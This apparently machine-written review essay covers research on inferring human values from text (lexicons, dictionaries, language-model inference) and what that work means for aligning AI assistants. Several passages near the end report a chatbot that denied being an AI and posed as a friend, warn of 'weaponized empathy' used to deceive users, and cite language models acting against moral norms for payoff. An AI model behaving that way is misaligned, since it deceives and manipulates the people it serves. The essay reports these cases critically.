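For *Predicting Human Activities from User-Generated Content*, the team searched Twitter for nearly 30,000 phrases such as "I went to the gym". They removed tweets where the user evidently hadn't done the activity, such as those beginning "I wish". A program then sorted the remaining activities into 1,024 clusters. One contained mostly cooking and another mostly exams. The team used the relatedness version of the phrase program, so the clusters group activities by topic rather than motive. This may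 have made values less useful for predicting the clusters.

The team trained a neural network on 200,000 users and tested it on another 10,000. For each user, the network received up to 100 earlier tweets, the user's profile, and 50 value scores calculated from the profile with the lexicon. It ranked types of activity by how likely the user was to report them. An easier version of the task used only the 50 most common types, while a harder one used 806, including a single type for all the rare activities.

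The table gives the percentage of correct first choices, averaged across activity types so that common ones don't dominate.

| Source | Other input | 50 types: without → with value scores (chance 2%) | 806 types: without → with value scores (chance 0.12%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson's dissertation | Tweets and profile | 2.62% → 2.86% | 0.32% → 0.15% |
| *Predicting Human Activities* | Tweets and profile | 2.11% → 2.54% | 0.32% → 0.15% |
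| *Predicting Human Activities* | Tweets only | 4.29% → 3.20% | 0.41% → 0.45% |

In the dissertation, value scores raised accuracy slightly on the easier task and halved it on the harder one. The paper's figures match the dissertation's for the harder task but differ for the easier one. Without value scores, what appears to be the same setup got 2.62% right in the dissertation and 2.11% in the paper. That difference is larger than the dissertation's improvement from adding value scores, so the improvement is too small to take seriously.

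On the easier task, the network did best with tweets alone, and adding value scores reduced its accuracy from 4.29% to 3.20%. The team reports that the network typically overfitted when it had value scores and profiles, meaning that it learned details of the training users that didn't apply to anyone else. On the harder task, value scores raised accuracy slightly, from 0.41% to 0.45%, when the network had no profile text.

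Values may still be useful for predicting behavior, despite these results. The scores came from profiles of perhaps a sentence or two, and a user's earlier tweets may already contain most of the same information. Each user had also done many things they never tweeted about, so a prediction marked wrong could still be true. Wilson concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence that value scores would help more generally, which seems right.

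Wilson also notes that none of the relationships in the dissertation shows that values cause behavior. The profile with the highest score for Family read "a mother to my son", and users with high Family scores tended to tweet about things like taking their family to the park. Having a child could explain both the profile and the trip to the park, even if these users value family no more than anyone else. It could also explain why people in both the United States and India who wrote about family had spent more of their week on child care.

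## What the work implies for representing human values and aligning AI

The values lexicon reduces a text to about 50 numbers, each of which measures how much the text concerns one topic. Consider two invented sentences:

- My family supports me in everything, and I love visiting my parents.
- My family controls me in everything, and I hate visiting my parents.

Each sentence has 12 words, two of which, "family" and "parents", are about family, so both get a word-frequency score of 2 ÷ 12, or 16.7%, for Family. Their embedding scores would probably be close too, since ten of the 12 words are the same and people use "love" and "hate" in similar contexts. The scores show that both writers are thinking about family, but not that one of them wants to spend less time with theirs.

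This matters less for comparing what bloggers in different countries write about, which is the kind of research the team built the lexicon for. An AI system that acts for someone needs to know more. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a better-paid job abroad. In a very simple model, the assistant would score each option like this:

score of an option = sum of (importance of each value to the user × effect of the option on that value)

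The lexicon doesn't measure how important a value is to someone. If the assistant treated the Family score as a measure of importance, it would advise both writers to stay near their parents. The scores also don't rank a person's values. For example, Relationships can never get a lower word-frequency score than Siblings, because it includes every word in Siblings. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show how much salary someone would give up to live near their family. The Schwartz survey is better at measuring approval and ranking values, but it doesn't measure trade-offs in a specific decision either.

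An imperfect score can still be useful if the system doesn't over-optimize it. Imbue (2021), an AI company, describes a model by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which users can express their true goals only through proxies. The users benefit at first but end up worse off as the system over-optimizes the proxies. Hadfield-Menell's solution is to let users update the proxies. For example, an assistant that treated a high Family score as a goal might at first suggest a phone call home and eventually fill every weekend with visits to relatives, unless the user could see and correct the score.

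### Later ways of representing values

Ryan Boyd, who led the 2015 study, later helped build a dictionary that starts from Schwartz's theory instead of from people's own words. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (2020), Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues argue that themes extracted from texts depend too much on which texts researchers use, so findings from different studies are hard to compare. At least two experts sorted each candidate word into one of the ten Schwartz values. The team then kept the 1,068 words that also tended to occur with others from the same value in real texts. To score a value, a program subtracts the frequency of all value words from the frequency of that value's words, much as researchers center survey scores.

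The resulting scores rank a person's values, but they still don't measure approval. "Safe" and "danger" both count toward security, because Ponizovskiy's team assumes that people who care about security use both words more often. That assumption would fit the reversed security result in the 13-country study, but it didn't work well for individuals. The team tested the dictionary on the essays and Facebook collection that Boyd and Wilson had used. In the essays, seven of the ten values correlated with the matching survey scores, at between .12 and .31, but security, power and conformity did not.

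The team also compared each person's whole order of values with their survey answers. Most people rank the ten values fairly similarly, so even a guess based on the average person would match quite well. The last column below removes this effect. The bottom row comes from a study by Dobewall and colleagues in which people close to the participants rated the participants' values.

| Source of the inferred values | Correlation with the person's own ranking | After removing the average ranking |
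| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary, essays | .41 | .20 |
| Dictionary, Facebook posts | .33 | .10 |
| Someone close to the person | .80 | .66 |

On Facebook, then, the dictionary picked up very little of how people's values differ. Accounting for negation and words such as "very" lowered the average correlation in the essays from .16 to .14. This is a bit surprising given the two sentences about family. Perhaps people asked to describe their values mostly write about things they approve of, so there was little to correct.

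The same word can also express opposite values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found more openness words in Republican party manifestos than in Democratic ones, although Republican supporters tend to value openness less. They suggest that people can use words like "freedom" and "liberty" to defend the status quo, for instance on gun ownership.

Other researchers have trained programs on texts that people labeled with values. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, had three people judge each of 5,270 arguments against a list of 54 values. One argument was that social media is good because it makes life easier, though it might make people less polite. To agree, a reader has to put comfort above politeness, a sort of trade-off that a list of topics leaves out. Their first programs were not very accurate, with an average F1 score of .25, where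 1 means finding every label without any false alarms, though the best result was .81.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tested whether a program detects values better when it uses their hierarchy. For each of about 74,000 sentences, the program first decided which broad groups, such as conservation, the sentence expressed, and then considered only the values in those groups. This didn't reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, because missing a group ruled out every value inside it. Adjusting the cutoff for each label helped more. The result doesn't count against Wilson's lexicon, which adds up words from the bottom of the tree and never rules out a category. But it suggests that a hierarchy can describe values well without being a good set of rules for detecting them.

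The labels in that dataset also distinguish sentences in which a value is attained from those in which something constrains it. Yeste and Rosso merged the two, so a sentence about a town becoming safer and one about it becoming more dangerous could both count as expressing security.

### Inference by language models

A language model can usually tell love from resentment, and researchers can instruct it to do so. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with a language model, uses a prompt to identify users' values. The prompt excludes questions that touch on a value without expressing a judgment and text that the user shared but didn't write, neither of which a word count can filter out.

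A language model can confuse a value that a person hasn't shown with one they reject. In early tests for *Value Faces* (2026), Gemma 3 27B often did this when rating the values in people's conversations, so the researchers added a warning to the prompt that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

Readers disagree about which values a post expresses, and this is also a problem for language models. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only .20, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at .17. Training GPT-4o on posts where people mostly agreed raised its correlation to .29. Adjusting its predictions for each person, based on their answers to 25 calibration questions, raised it to .33. The adjusted model predicted a person's ratings better than another person's ratings did.

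For eight of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The team suggests that people may project their own values onto what they read. If so, a personalized model would learn to do the same.

Yun and colleagues tested something closer to what an assistant would do. In their chatbot study, a language model also answered open questions on the participants' behalf, such as whether a thriving society depends more on community or on individual freedom. It wrote four versions of each answer, and participants rated how much each sounded like them without knowing which was which. On a scale where 0% is the lowest possible rating and 100% the highest, the results were:

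| What the model used | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's survey scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's views | 35% |

The survey version used only 19 numbers but did nearly as well as the chat version (73% versus 77%). With 20 participants in their twenties, that difference is too small to show that conversation is the better source. The chat version may also have gained from copying the person's style, since the ratings covered both tone and opinion. But both versions did much better than random values, so even a rough profile seems to be enough to produce answers that people recognize as their own.

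### Ratings, words or conduct

The same choice between sources arises in value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. In one approach, inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what people do and infers the goals that would explain it, so it doesn't rely on how people describe themselves. But Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, points out that behavior doesn't always reflect values and that people's feedback is often biased. For example, someone may sincerely want to eat healthily and still order a burger after a stressful day.

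In a 2022 column quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a different objection. She wrote that notions such as kindness are far more "complex and context-dependent" than anything inverse reinforcement learning had mastered by then. Language models now handle such notions much more fluently, but that fluency doesn't show which of a person's actions reflect their values.

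Biased behavior also complicates Boyd and Wilson's use of behavior to judge measures of values. If people often act against their values, even a perfect measure of values would predict behavior poorly, and a measure of habits might predict it better. The weak predictions in the team's studies are therefore not good evidence that text fails to reveal values, and stronger predictions wouldn't have proved that it does reveal them.

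Conflicts between the sources may be more useful to an assistant than any one source. If someone rates health highly, never mentions it and eats badly, the assistant could ask whether they want help changing their diet or would prefer to be left alone. It can't decide that for them from any measure of their past words or behavior.

### Whose values count

Mihalcea's later writing on alignment is mostly about whose data and preferences shape AI. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) borrow psychologists' term for samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations, and argue that AI has a similarly narrow base. Collecting data from the web excludes groups with little or no internet access, whom they put at 37% of the world's population. They also cite a survey of Mechanical Turk in which 75% of workers were from the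 United States and 16% from India.

The paper distinguishes two sources of bias. Knowledge bias comes from a model's initial training data. Alignment bias comes from later training, which determines how people can access the model's knowledge and can shift the model toward certain preferences. In one invented example, a Romanian boy asks an AI system for male role models, and it recommends the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because of his lasting impact on the country. The system has information about Ceaușescu but lacks a Romanian's view of him.

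Mihalcea and colleagues want developers to collect preferences from more cultures, for instance by having language models talk with people in each one. They also discuss pluralistic alignment, which aims to accommodate diverse preferences in a single model. Epstein's team instead fits predictions to each individual. That makes sense for a personal assistant or a social media feed but doesn't help when one decision affects many people who want different things.

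Much of the paper's criticism also applies to the values lexicon, which it doesn't discuss. The lexicon's first words came partly from surveys outside the United States, but Mechanical Turk workers arranged them, and the later comparison of 13 countries used only blogs in English. Kiesel's dataset is even narrower, since 5,020 of its 5,270 arguments come from the United States.

Mihalcea has continued to work on related questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites two papers that Mihalcea co-wrote, one on whether language models can account for human moral judgment and a 2025 paper titled *Language model alignment in multilingual trolley problems*. In a post about a May 2025 keynote, Mihalcea (2025) called learning from many cultures a key to the success of language technology.

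Mihalcea thus explicitly connects alignment with culture. Other researchers have connected the original values project with alignment. For example, Epstein and colleagues cite the 2015 study as earlier work on measuring values and present their own research as part of the effort to align social media with human values. The idea of using lexicon scores to guide an assistant is only an inference from these lines of work, and Wilson's tests of the lexicon are not enough to support that use.

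### From describing values to choosing actions

Even if researchers could measure everyone's values perfectly, an AI system would still need a rule for what to do when those values conflict. For example, if 70% of a community values tradition most, that doesn't settle how the system should treat a member who wants to leave.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Yun and colleagues cite, argues that alignment should look for "fair principles for alignment that receive reflective endorsement" from people with different moral beliefs, rather than try to identify the true moral principles. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) draws on contractualism, a tradition in ethics that bases moral rules on what people could agree to. On either view, data about values are useful because finding terms people would accept requires knowing what they care about, but the data don't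 determine those terms. People might also change their minds after hearing each other's reasons, and a count of what they wrote beforehand wouldn't reflect that.

Descriptions of people's values have a larger role in inverse reinforcement learning, where the system tries to learn what people value in order to help them get it. This approach is more plausible for one user with harmless goals. But a user who values power may want help with something that hurts other people, and an accurate profile would make the assistant better at providing that help.

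A system may also fail to act on values it represents correctly. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put language models in repeated games where moral norms conflicted with self-interest. The models often failed to behave morally even when the moral context was explicit, particularly when moral behavior would have lowered their payoffs.

### Inferring values without asking

Ponizovskiy and colleagues note that inferring values from existing text avoids some of the biases in questionnaires and lets researchers study people they couldn't otherwise reach, including writers from earlier periods. Researchers can also follow changes over years without repeated surveys. Even a noisy measure can be informative for comparing large groups, and these comparisons don't require knowing what a particular person values.

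The case is weaker for individuals, because the inference may be wrong and the person may never find out. In Yun and colleagues' study, only 30% of the model's scores matched the participants' own exactly on a six-point scale, although 64% were within one point. Yet 13 of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. People may therefore trust such a profile more than its accuracy justifies.

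That trust makes manipulation easier. Yun's team warns of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them. In one of the study's chats, the bot denied being an AI and described itself as a friend. A company that knew which users valued security could frighten them into buying insurance. Its profiles wouldn't need to be very accurate, since a small improvement in persuasion can be profitable across millions of users.

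The myPersonality data show how hard it is to consent to such uses in advance. After Mihalcea's team used the donated posts, Ponizovskiy's team received counts of word categories in those posts and reported that regulations required no ethical approval for secondary data. In 2018, Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the data with other researchers. Facebook banned the myPersonality app that August, saying its operators had not agreed to an audit and had shared information with only limited protections.

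Even so, Peters and Matz were able to give posts from the same collection to GPT-4 for their 2023 study. The people who wrote the posts had agreed to share their data with researchers, but they could hardly have known how much a computer could infer from it a decade later. Inferring values silently is harder to justify for an AI assistant, because it can ask its user. It could show the user what it has inferred and from which messages, and let them correct or delete those inferences.
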